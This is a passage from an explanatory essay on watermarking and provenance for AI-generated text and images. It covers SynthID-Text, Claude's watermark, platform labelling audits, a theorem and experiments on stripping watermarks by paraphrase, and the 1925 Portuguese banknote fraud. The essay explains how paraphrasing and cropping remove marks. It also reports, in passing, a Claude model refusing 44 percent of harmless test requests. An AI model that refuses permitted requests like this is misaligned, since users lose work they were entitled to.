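- *z* = (13 − 10) / √5 ≈ 1.3

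About one unmarked text in eight would have 13 or more green tokens, so this result is weak evidence of a watermark. A detector can provide strong evidence about a page of text but almost none about a single sentence.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested reporting a watermark only when *z* is above 4, which should happen by chance in about 3 out of 100,000 unmarked texts. They tested the scheme on 200-token passages from a small open model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector found the mark in 98.4 percent of the passages. Those it missed were typically passages the model had memorised from human writing, where few alternative words were likely.

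This calculation treats each token as a separate coin toss, which is wrong for repeated phrases. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name fifty times gains fifty green tokens from one toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair of words only once.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Green lists change what the model writes. Suppose the next word could be "grey", with a probability of 90 percent, or "leaden", with 10 percent. With the boost that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their test, "leaden" would come up about 17 percent of the time, averaged over many lists. A reader might not notice that the model was using its second-best word more often than it should.

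Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text to avoid this. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published the method in the journal *Nature*. It chooses each token by a small tournament. A single round works like this:

1. Software hashes the key together with the last four tokens.
2. It uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1.
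3. The model draws two candidates according to its usual probabilities. They may be the same word.
4. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a random draw settles ties.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and "overcast" has the value 1 while "grey" has the value 0. "Overcast" then wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance rises from 1/2 to 3/4. After some other sets of four tokens, the values will be reversed and its chance will fall to 1/4. Its average chance is still 1/2. In the same way, "leaden" would still average 10 percent. Dathathri and colleagues show that these averages always equal the model's original probabilities, provided each match has exactly two candidates.

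The full method has more rounds, each with new values. Three rounds need eight candidates, and most of the experiments in the *Nature* paper used thirty rounds. To test a text, the detector averages all the values that its tokens received:

- score = total of the values / (number of rounds × number of tokens)

Unmarked text should score about 0.5. If the next word is equally likely to be either of two words, a one-round tournament raises the expected score to 0.625. If one of the two has a probability of 95 percent, the expected score is only 0.524, because both candidates in the tournament are usually the same word. If a word has a probability of 100 percent, the candidates are always the same and the tournament adds no watermark.

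One drawback of the method is that a fixed key makes the model's answers to the same question more alike. The same four tokens can also repeat within an answer and produce the same values again, which can get the model stuck in a loop. The software therefore leaves the watermark out when a sequence of four tokens recurs.

### The trial on Gemini's users

To test whether people would notice the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini chatbot questions to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02 percent lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also had people compare a smaller model's marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The raters showed no significant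 preference on any of five measures, including correctness and helpfulness.

These results are good evidence that the watermark doesn't make chat answers noticeably worse. They are weaker evidence about rare mistakes, because users rate only some answers and may not spot an error. Google also ran the live trial itself and published only the totals.

Outsiders can test the open-source version of SynthID-Text, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) did so on two open models. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than rerunning the same model with different random numbers did. On programming tasks, one model's share of correct answers fell by three percentage points, and the other's showed no measurable change. The detector did little better than guessing when it checked code for the watermark, which was a bigger problem for programmers than any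 drop in correct answers.

### How often does unmarked text pass as marked?

A detector's success rate, like a cashier's, means little without its false-positive rate, the share of unmarked items that it reports as marked. OpenAI has given both figures for its text watermark, textGrain. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), textGrain combines random lists like Kirchenbauer's with a method that, like SynthID-Text, preserves the model's probabilities. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A university that ran 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves through a detector with that false-positive rate should expect it to flag about 100.

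Even a 1 percent false-positive rate may be too optimistic. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, point out that for many schemes the promised rate is an average over all the keys an issuer could pick, but each issuer uses only one. Suppose nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10 percent of it. The average is 1 percent, but an issuer with the tenth key would wrongly accuse one honest writer in ten.

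Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys for each scheme. They had to rebuild OpenAI's detector from its technical report. The rebuilt detector's false-positive rate averaged near 1 percent, but it was well above that for some keys.

SynthID-Text had a different problem. No formula gives the scores its more sensitive detector would produce by chance, so whoever runs it sets the cut-off by testing a sample of unmarked text. The cut-off is reliable only if later texts resemble that sample. When Dao and colleagues tested the detector on ordinary, unmarked Python code, it wrongly flagged more than the intended 1 percent with every key, and more than 40 percent with the worst key. They could not test the detectors that Google and Anthropic run, whose settings are secret, so the real rates may be lower.

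An issuer can reduce the risk from a bad key by requiring stronger evidence. Dao and colleagues set the threshold by multiplying the chance of having picked a bad key by the false-positive rate allowed for a good one. If the issuer allows half a percent for each, the detector should report a mark only when chance would produce the result less than once in 40,000 texts, which is slightly stricter than the *z* > 4 rule. The stricter threshold makes the detector miss more marked texts. The method also works only for schemes with a formula for the probability of a chance result, so it can't fix SynthID-Text's sample-based detector.

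### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The company traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic has not published its settings, such as the number of rounds.

The watermark applies to all text from supported models, including text generated through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Users can't turn it off. Models launched in the EU from 2 August had to have it from the start, while older models had until 2 December, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. By early December, Anthropic listed all 19 of its models as supporting it. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

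Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. OpenAI started more narrowly in October by letting developers who use its models opt in, and it planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

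A passage from Claude carries more of the watermark's signal when Claude had more free choices while writing it. A short reply contains few choices. A long factual passage may also leave little room, since when naming *Principia Mathematica*, for example, Claude has to follow "Principia" with "Mathematica". Code is similar, although Claude has more freedom in the comments meant for human readers. When Claude only corrects someone's grammar, nearly all the words are still the person's, and a handful of corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected.

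Translation is different because Claude chooses every word, so a novelist who has Claude translate her book gets a text with a strong watermark, even though the story is hers.

### Users' objections

Claude's new watermark angered some subscribers. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that dozens of people had posted about cancelling. The reporters interviewed four of them. Anthropic said it saw no broader trend. Gizmodo quoted one user who asked why someone outside the EU should have their work watermarked.

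A common worry was that other people would misread the mark. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* quotes a user who had supplied the instructions, the decisions and "countless refinements", and who regarded Claude as just a tool. The philosopher who wrote the article has some sympathy. A researcher who writes in a second language may ask Claude to put their own ideas into fluent English, and the paper will have the same watermark as a list of productivity tips that Claude wrote alone. Axios noted a similar problem for company press offices, since a press release that Claude only tidied up might test as marked.

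The watermark cannot resolve this objection. Anthropic says a detected mark does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

Nemecek and colleagues collected four other complaints from online discussions: that the watermark makes the output worse, secretly identifies the user, is easy to remove, and is impossible to escape. The last two contradict each other, and tests of the general method support neither. The mark usually remains detectable after light editing, but thorough rewording removes it.

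The complaint about identity is the hardest to settle. Anthropic says that the watermark contains nothing about the user, and the published method adds no such information. But a company could give each customer a different key, then identify who generated a text by checking which key matched. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was doing this or using a single key for everyone. Nemecek and colleagues argue that an independent auditor should be able to inspect how Anthropic assigns its keys, though they don't accuse it of giving customers different ones. Outsiders can already check another of Anthropic's assurances, that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and so far their checks haven't contradicted it.

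### Images and sound

Google's watermark for pictures, SynthID-Image, works differently from its text watermark. After the image generator finishes the picture, a second program, the encoder, makes small changes across the pixels. A third program, the decoder, later looks for those changes.

Google trained the encoder and decoder together. Training rewards the pair when the decoder recognises marked images and passes over unmarked ones, subject to a limit on how different the marked image may look:

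- difference(original image, marked image) ≤ limit

During training, software crops, compresses or otherwise alters the marked images before the decoder sees them, so the encoder learns to make changes that survive such treatment. Larger changes would allow a tougher mark, but people might start to see it. Flat logos and black-and-white pictures are particularly hard to mark because they have little detail to hide the changes.

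Some other systems add the mark during generation. Tree-Ring, for example, puts a pattern into the random noise that the generator turns into a picture. Google preferred to add the mark afterwards so that one system could cover all its image generators, including future ones. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for Google's partners. They altered 10,000 marked photographs in 30 ways, such as rotating them, adding noise or applying filters. With the false-positive rate set at 0.1 percent, the decoder found the mark 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 90.62 percent for the best rival. With every alteration at its most severe, the rates fell to 99.72 and 83.37 percent. In a separate study, people looked for flaws in marked and unmarked images, and SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws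 than any rival.

The developers ran these tests themselves, and the tests cover everyday alterations but not every deliberate attack. The false-positive rate also matters more for a system meant to check much of the web. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a platform that tested a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million of them.

Unlike SynthID-Text as published, the image watermark SynthID-O can also hold a message. It has room for 136 bits, enough for a code that identifies which company's generator made the picture. Reading the whole code correctly is harder than detecting the watermark, because one wrong bit changes the code.

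Software can mark sound much as it marks pictures, by making small changes to the recording instead of to pixels. Gowal and colleagues give no test results for audio, but they expect their conclusions about deployment and security to apply to it. They mention one practical advantage, which is that software can mark the beginning of a recording or video while the model is still generating the rest, whereas it has to wait for a picture to be complete.

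### How far the resemblance to paper goes

A text watermark forms as the model writes, much as a paper watermark forms while the sheet is still wet, so nothing has to be added to the finished item. SynthID-Image marks an image after it has been generated, which makes it closer to the seals on Chinese notes, which officials stamped onto paper that someone else had already made.

A photocopier reproduces the ink on a banknote but not the varying thickness of the paper that forms the watermark, so a shopkeeper can detect the copy by holding it to the light. Copying and pasting a marked text, however, reproduces its watermark perfectly. This is useful for an AI company, because the claim that Claude helped write a text is equally true of every copy. It wouldn't work for money, where the watermark has to distinguish the original from copies.

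A paper watermark is also complete on every note, so a shopkeeper who knows the design can recognise it at a glance, and a portrait of Benjamin Franklin doesn't appear in plain paper by chance. A text watermark builds up over many words, and text written without AI can match it by chance. The detector's result therefore depends on the length of the passage, the kind of writing and the cut-off the issuer chose.

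The greatest difference is that a reader without the key has no way to check text for a watermark as simple as holding a banknote up to the light. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested from the outside whether Claude's text was marked. He had Claude write a sentence containing a forty-digit number and then pick one of four fruits. If a watermark depended on the preceding tokens, changing the last digit should change which fruit Claude favoured, however the sentence began.

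In September 2026 he tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as marked, and two older models that it did not yet list. The share of answers naming the fruit Fable chose most often varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for the older models' most common choices. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. In a similar test, the answers of an open model with no watermark varied by 59 points.

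Desyatirikov repeated the test in November, after Anthropic had listed the two older models as marked. Sonnet 5's results now varied by 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's, but Haiku 4.5's still showed almost no variation. He thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's results, but says only Anthropic's own detector could show whether the model's answers are marked.

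## Why can a digital mark be stripped, and what does a missing mark tell us?

A paper watermark is part of the sheet, so removing it means damaging the note. Few people would want to try, because a shopkeeper who holds a note to the light and sees no watermark will refuse it. Losing a digital mark harms the holder much less, and people often lose one without meaning to.

### Accidental loss

A picture easily loses its signed record when someone takes a screenshot, converts the file or uploads it to social media. Digital watermarks survive such handling much better, but not always. In July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 pictures from the company's own image generator. According to GDN Online, the detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55 percent of them once reporters had cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta said on its website that the detector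 could identify cropped images. In response to the test, the company said that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

Ordinary editing can remove a text watermark. A student who has Claude draft an essay and then rewrites it in her own words may remove the watermark without knowing it was there. Anthropic warns that translating the text or mixing it into other writing can have the same effect. According to Rijo, the detection rate for OpenAI's text watermark falls from about 80 percent to 17 percent once a quarter of the words have changed.

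### What platforms keep and show

A platform can keep the mark in the file so other people can check it. It can also read the mark and show viewers a label saying the post is AI-made. Some platforms do only one of these.

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms in October 2025. All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube told viewers anything. Its notice was in a description that viewers had to click to open, and it called the video "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

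In the same month Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported on a larger sample of 516 posts of AI-made images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Some failures began before the upload, since Meta did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to content made on its meta.ai site. However, IPTC noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled all of the OpenAI content.

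The latest audit dates from September 2026, after the EU's marking rules took effect. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded these to four platforms and looked for labels a day later.

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 |
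| X | 17 | 7 |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 36 (61%) |

Missing marks explain only a few of the failures. Seven of the uploads came from Luma, the only tool whose files had no machine-readable mark. The platforms labelled 34 of the other 52, or 65 percent. They labelled every upload from Google's Gemini but only one of the seven from Kling AI, a video and image generator whose files had ordinary metadata without a signed record.

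Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently attached a new signed record to the posts it had labelled. A labelled video saved from another platform and reposted elsewhere would usually carry neither the label nor the original record.

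These audits used files straight from the generator, but the posts people see have often been through several apps, and some come from people who want to deceive. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of the results by eye. They identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or altered content that could pass for authentic. Only 14 of them had an AI label. The sample is small, and the researchers counted a post as generated only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

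The low rate doesn't show why the other 29 deepfakes had no label. Some may have come from tools that add no mark. Others may have lost their marks on the way, or someone may have removed the marks on purpose.

### Can a watermark withstand a determined adversary?

Soon after Sora's release, online services began removing its visible logo from videos. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, and their designers hope that removing one will spoil the content, just as removing a watermark from paper spoils the paper.

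Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether that is possible. They call a watermark strong if no adversary with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as small edits. Their proof shows that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

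- The adversary can judge quality, at least up to the standard of the marked model's own answers.
- Small changes connect the good answers to one another. Each change must have some chance of leaving the answer as good as before, and the connections must be close enough that an adversary could arrive at any good answer, wherever they started.

A "good" answer here means a good response to the original request. For example, a cheating student can use any unmarked essay that would earn the same grade, even if it differs from the watermarked one.

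The proof depends on the detector's false-positive rate. A detector that rarely flags unmarked essays must treat the great majority of possible good essays as unmarked. If the adversary's final essay no longer depends on the one they started with, it will therefore probably pass as unmarked. For a false-positive rate of *ε*, the main version of the theorem gives

- chance of success ≈ (1 − *ε*) / 2

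or 49.5 percent when *ε* is 1 percent. That version needs the second assumption to hold only for answers of at least middling quality. If it holds for nearly all of them, the chance approaches 1 − *ε*, or 99 percent. Nobody could do better than that, because the detector would flag even an unrelated essay 1 percent of the time.

An attacker doesn't need the secret key or a model as good as the marked one to strip the mark. Someone with an equally good model that had no watermark could use that instead.

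Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so a model able to write a good essay should also be able to grade one. The second assumption fails when a question has only one right answer, but then the model has no choices in which to place a watermark either. They also expected better models to help adversaries more than defenders. In their experiments, they removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks with only a slight loss of quality.

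*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on text and found them doubtful in practice. If the second assumption held, a heavily altered text should eventually give no clue to the text it came from. But in all 4,555 tests, language models correctly identified which of two starting texts an altered version came from. On the first assumption, the best automated judge of quality scored only about 77 percent against human judgments. Attempts to remove three kinds of watermark succeeded 26 percent of the time, but only about 10 percent once people had rejected the texts that had become worse.

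These results show that removal was harder in 2025 than the theorem might suggest, but one attempt in ten still worked, so they don't show that the watermarks were strong. A text can also keep traces of its origin after losing its watermark, as happened in the successful attempts. Language models have improved a great deal since then and should now be better judges.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) raises a different objection for computer programs, arguing that no adversary can reliably judge whether an altered program still does exactly what the request asked for. That task is closely related to the halting problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop, which no general method can solve for every program. The objection weakens the theorem for code, but many people would settle for a program that passes a few tests. It also does little to help watermark designers, because code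 is hard to watermark in the first place.

### What are the odds that an unmarked picture is AI-made?

Suppose that half of all images are AI-made and that 80 percent of those have a mark the viewer can read. Suppose also that there are no false positives, so no real photograph appears to have an AI mark. Out of 100 images, 50 are real and unmarked, 40 are AI-made and marked, and 10 are AI-made and unmarked. The chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is then

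- 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent

If only 30 percent of the AI images have a readable mark, 35 of them are unmarked, and the chance rises to

- 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5) ≈ 41 percent

The viewer would have guessed 50 percent before looking for a mark, so in the second case its absence is only weak evidence. In general, if *a* is the share of images that are AI-made and *r* is the share of those with a readable mark,

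- chance that an unmarked image is AI-made = *a*(1 − *r*) / (*a*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *a*)

The answer depends heavily on how common AI images are to begin with:

| Share of images that are AI-made | Chance if 80% have a readable mark | Chance if 30% have a readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 17% | 41% |
| 90% | 64% | 86% |

A few false positives would hardly change these figures. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of real photographs, the figure in the first example would still round to 17 percent.

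A viewer can read a mark on an AI image only if the AI tool added one, the mark survived, and the viewer has a way to read it. If each of these happens 90 percent of the time, only 73 percent of AI images will have a mark the viewer can read. The lack of ways to read marks was still a serious problem in August 2026. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked thirteen companies with AI tools and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own tool.

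The calculation also treats every AI image as equally likely to have a mark. But people who mean to deceive have the most reason to remove it, so a missing mark is least informative for the images that matter most. The posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined give a rough idea of the effect. Of the 400 posts, 43 were deepfakes, or about 11 percent. Among the posts without an AI label, at least 7.5 percent were deepfakes, so a viewer who took a missing label as proof that a post was real would have been wrong at least that often.

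The same reasoning explains why a missing watermark is strong evidence against a banknote. The issuer puts a watermark in every note of a modern series, and it survives folding, dirt and years of use. Genuine notes without one are extremely rare, so the cashier can confidently refuse a note that lacks it.

### Several marks at once

An issuer can add both a signed record and a digital watermark, so that losing one still leaves the other. Suppose that 40 percent of pictures keep their signed record and 80 percent keep their watermark. If the two losses are unrelated, the share that keeps at least one mark is

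- 1 − (0.6 × 0.2) = 88 percent

The downloads that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined support this approach, since some watermarks remained after the platforms discarded the signed records. But the platforms also have to look for them. TikTok labelled neither the picture nor the video made with OpenAI's tools, although OpenAI uses both kinds of mark.

Layering marks helps less against deliberate removal, because someone who knows about both marks will try to remove both. The losses are then related, so the 88 percent figure no longer applies.

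### Fingerprints

A fingerprint can't be stripped from a picture's file because it is stored separately. The issuer's software computes a compact description of each picture and stores it in a database with a copy of the signed record. If someone later finds the picture without its record, software can compute the description again and search for a match. The Bank of England's ledgers similarly helped it against the forgers of Operation Bernhard.

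A fingerprint, unlike the hash in a digital signature, has to match copies that are not identical. Collomosse and Parsons describe how Adobe trained its fingerprinting software to ignore resizing and compression but to react to edits that change what a picture shows. Otherwise a doctored photograph could bring up the record of the original. A second program then compares the picture with each likely candidate to reduce false matches. By 2024 Adobe was fingerprinting many millions of pictures a day from its Firefly image generator.

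Fingerprint matching is still inexact. A web browser that checked every picture without a record would have to send a query for each one, which would be slow and would reveal what people were looking at. If a search finds nothing, the viewer can't tell whether the picture ever had a record. Collomosse and Parsons therefore suggest combining fingerprints with a watermark that signals to the software when a search is worthwhile. That makes searching practical, but pictures without the watermark go unchecked. No fingerprint database can help with a picture that the toolmaker never recorded.

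### Catching careless users

Many people who post AI content make no effort to hide it. Among the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues classed as AI-generated or computer-rendered, 14 still had Gemini's small logo in the corner. Even a mark that is easy to remove lets a platform label posts like these automatically.

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Reuters (*Meta's AI detector fails on cropped AI images*, 2026) that catching 90 percent of cases would still be far better than catching none. Despite their theorem, Zhang and colleagues also see a use for weak watermarks, which can make cheating and misinformation less convenient and help AI companies keep generated text out of the training data for new models.

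Banknote features also work best against casual forgers, but a central bank can measure its success by the total number of counterfeits, because each fake £20 note does about the same damage. The harm from fake pictures and videos varies far more. A platform could label millions of harmless AI cat videos and miss one fabricated video of a candidate the day before an election. A high labelling rate could even make that video more convincing through the implied truth effect.

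### Could people refuse unmarked content?

Cashiers refuse notes without a watermark, so viewers could in principle refuse pictures without a signed record of their origin. A deceiver would then gain nothing by stripping an AI mark, because viewers would refuse the unmarked picture anyway. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, described the prospect to The Washington Post as a "potential dystopia" in which people must mistrust every photo and video until someone proves it real.

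The rule works for money because the central bank marks every note and the customer can usually pay with another one. Neither is true of photographs. If one real photograph in five had a signed record that viewers could check, a viewer who followed the rule would reject the other four. Old family pictures and most news archives would be rejected because they predate such records.

The harm would fall mainly on people who had done nothing wrong. Someone with an older or cheaper phone could not sign a video of a flood or a police beating. Another witness's phone might sign the video, but a messaging app might discard the record before the video reached a journalist. A third might remove the record for fear that it would identify her. An official caught on camera could then dismiss the footage because it had no record. Indicator already lists real images that people dismiss as synthetic among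 the challenges for AI labels.

Writers would be even worse off, because they have no equivalent of a camera that signs its photos. An AI company can watermark its model's text, but an essay without that watermark wasn't necessarily written by a human.

People whose genuine work was refused would need a way to appeal, and platforms have done little to provide one even for ordinary labelling mistakes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when human-made work was mislabelled as AI. TikTok told users they could not remove an automatic label.

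Refusing an unmarked picture is more reasonable when the person who asked for it can ask for another one. An insurer could tell a customer to photograph a dented car again with an app that signs its pictures, or send someone to inspect the car. A newspaper that receives the only video of an explosion can't ask for another, so its editors would have to compare the buildings with maps, look for other witnesses and speak to the person who filmed it.

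## Can a genuine mark end up on the wrong thing?

A missing mark leaves the checker without an answer, but a genuine mark on the wrong item misleads them. A genuine mark can end up on the wrong item when someone copies a whole item together with its mark, moves the mark to a different item, or tricks the real issuer into marking something false.

### Copying an item with its mark

A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, because the issuer agreed to honour one note and there are now two. A repeated serial number can reveal that a copy exists, as with the notes from Operation Bernhard, but it doesn't show which of the two notes is false.

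Copying a signed photograph or a watermarked text does not make its mark false. The statement that a certain camera took the picture on a certain day is true of every copy readers download.

Copies matter again when people use a photograph to claim something they should receive only once. A driver could send the same signed picture of a dented car to two insurers, and each would find a valid record. The insurers would discover the double claim only by comparing files, much as a bank compares serial numbers.

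### The Portuguese banknotes of 1925

Artur Alves Reis, a Portuguese businessman, forged documents and used them to get the Bank of Portugal's own printer to make banknotes for him.

Reis planned the fraud in 1924, while in prison for embezzlement, according to Spink's *The Portuguese Banknote Case*. The Bank of Portugal was a private company with the exclusive right to issue notes in mainland Portugal, and its note registers were incomplete. *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004) adds that Reis had noticed that none of the Bank's departments was responsible for preventing duplicate numbers.

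Reis invented a contract with the government of Angola, then a Portuguese colony. It authorised him to arrange a £1 million loan in return for the right to issue Bank of Portugal notes there. A notary and the consulates of France, Germany and Britain authenticated the contract, so the false document carried several genuine marks.

In December 1924 his Dutch accomplice, Karel Marang, took the scheme to Waterlow & Sons, a security printer in London. Marang showed the chairman, Sir William Waterlow, a Portuguese note that another firm had printed. Sir William explained that his firm printed a different one, the 500-escudo note with a portrait of Vasco da Gama, and Marang agreed to have that instead. Marang said that his group would overprint the notes with "ANGOLA" after delivery. He also asked for secrecy, saying that some people within the Bank opposed the plan.

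Sir William wanted the Bank's permission to use its plates, and Marang brought him a letter granting it, which Reis had forged. Sir William also wrote to the Bank directly, but Spink reports that his letter never arrived. Henry Romer, the firm's representative in Lisbon, warned him several times that the plan was illegal, but Sir William dismissed the warnings. On 6 January 1925 he signed a contract to print 200,000 notes. The firm charged £1,500 for notes with a face value of about £1 million. In July Marang ordered another 380,000.

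Reis had to tell the printer which serial numbers to use. He thought the Bank would notice numbers it had never issued, so he studied notes in circulation and had Waterlow print the same numbers. He made mistakes with 90,000 notes in the first order and never spent them. When the second order came in, Sir William realised the numbers repeated those on the Bank's own notes, but another forged letter assured him that the Bank intended this.

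Rumours of forgery began almost as soon as the notes entered circulation. According to Wigan, a suspicious bank manager sent one to the Bank of Portugal, which replied that it was perfectly good. In May the Bank publicly denied that there were any forgeries. Reis meanwhile founded his own bank and used it to buy shares in the Bank of Portugal, the only institution that could start proceedings against counterfeiters of its notes. By early November he controlled about 10,000 of its 97,000 shares.

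### How duplicate numbers exposed the fraud

In October Reis stopped keeping the new notes in numerical order, hoping to make them less suspicious. But a teller at a money-changing firm in Porto became suspicious on seeing large quantities of brand-new notes out of order and reported them to the Bank. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 December, a team led by the Bank's governor searched the stocks of new notes in the city and found four pairs with matching numbers.

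A shopkeeper could hardly have found such a pair. There were 600,000 genuine notes of this design and eventually about 210,000 illicit ones. If they were thoroughly mixed, someone who compared *n* of them would expect to find

- matching pairs ≈ 210,000 × (*n* / 810,000)²

With 100 notes, the expected number of pairs is 0.003, or about one chance in 300 of finding one. With 10,000 notes, it is 32. Anyone could read the serial numbers, but only someone who handled notes in bulk could use them to detect the fraud.

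The Bank could not yet tell the good notes from the bad, so on 7 December it announced that it would exchange every note of the design. By 16 December people had handed in 715,577, although the Bank had issued only 600,000. Spink gives the final number of illicit notes as 209,718, while Casemine's summary of the later court case, *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, puts the number exchanged at 207,706. Waterlow's experts eventually showed the Bank how to tell the notes apart, but the Bank had already examined an illicit one and passed it.

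Reis confessed at his trial in 1930. He received eight years in prison and twelve in exile, and left prison in 1945. Marang served an eleven-month sentence in the Netherlands. The illicit notes amounted to only 0.88 percent of Portugal's GDP in 1925, but Wigan argues that the scandal destroyed confidence in the democratic republic, which fell to a military coup less than six months later.

The Bank sued Waterlow for its losses. Waterlow replied that the Bank had lost only the cost of printing, because it didn't have to redeem its notes in gold and could always print more. In 1932 the House of Lords, Britain's highest court at the time, rejected this argument by three votes to two. The majority held that a bank gives up real purchasing power whenever it issues a note. They awarded the Bank £610,392, its loss of £1,098,822 minus the £488,430 it had recovered from the conspirators.

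Examining one of these notes could show who had printed it, but not whether the Bank had ordered it. A complete register of the Bank's orders would have shown that, as would a reply from the Bank through a messenger whom Marang didn't control. Papers Past's *False Bank Notes*, a 1932 newspaper report, describes how nearly all of Waterlow's correspondence with the Bank passed through Marang's hands.

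### The camera that signed a flying pug

In August 2025 Nikon released software that added support for Content Credentials to its Z6III camera. It offered the service mainly to media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. On 4 September, eight days after the release, the company confirmed a flaw.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, discovered that he could make his Nikon Z6III sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. Over the next few weeks he also got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The result was an exact digital copy of the generated image, not a photograph of a screen, which Sony's check for three-dimensional subjects is meant to catch.

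This was a digital version of the trick on Waterlow. The camera signed the picture of the pug when it should not have. The signature correctly matched the picture, and nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography.

Young and colleagues explain why this is hard to prevent on devices the user controls. Most devices can stop someone from copying a secret key, but they can do very little to stop an unauthorised program from using it there. Phones are easier to protect than ordinary computers, because Android and iOS can report whether the signing software is running unmodified.

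Nikon suspended the service within days, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported. Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users that it was revoking every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid. Honest photographers therefore lost their proof too. The service had used the flawed software from the beginning, so Nikon had no earlier date before which it could still vouch for signed pictures.

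The Bank of Portugal had protected honest holders by exchanging their bad notes for good ones. This worked because the holder of a 500-escudo note only wanted 500 escudos. Nikon had no equivalent remedy, because a viewer wants to know whether the camera took the picture, and a new certificate can't establish that afterwards.

### Revocation works only if someone checks

Revoking a certificate doesn't change the files already signed with it. Verification software has to check whether the certificate has been revoked, and in September 2025 the available tools did so only if the user changed a setting. Horshack's pictures therefore still passed. When he turned on the revocation check, they failed, as they should. PetaPixel reports that he asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default.

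Checking the camera's certificate at the time of signing would not have been enough, because a stored result from that day, 1 September 2025, would have shown it in good standing. The checker needs to know what the issuer has learned since then. The Bank of England had the same difficulty in 1758, when it advertised the numbers of the notes the highwayman had stolen but could not make innkeepers check for them.

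Some cameras also kept signing after Nikon suspended the service. The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but it didn't remove old ones from cameras whose owners had not connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could and that the makers of checking tools had to do the rest. In tests published the following year by Golaszewski and colleagues, approved tools still accepted certificates known to be compromised, which suggests that the makers were slow to act.

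Nikon's service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

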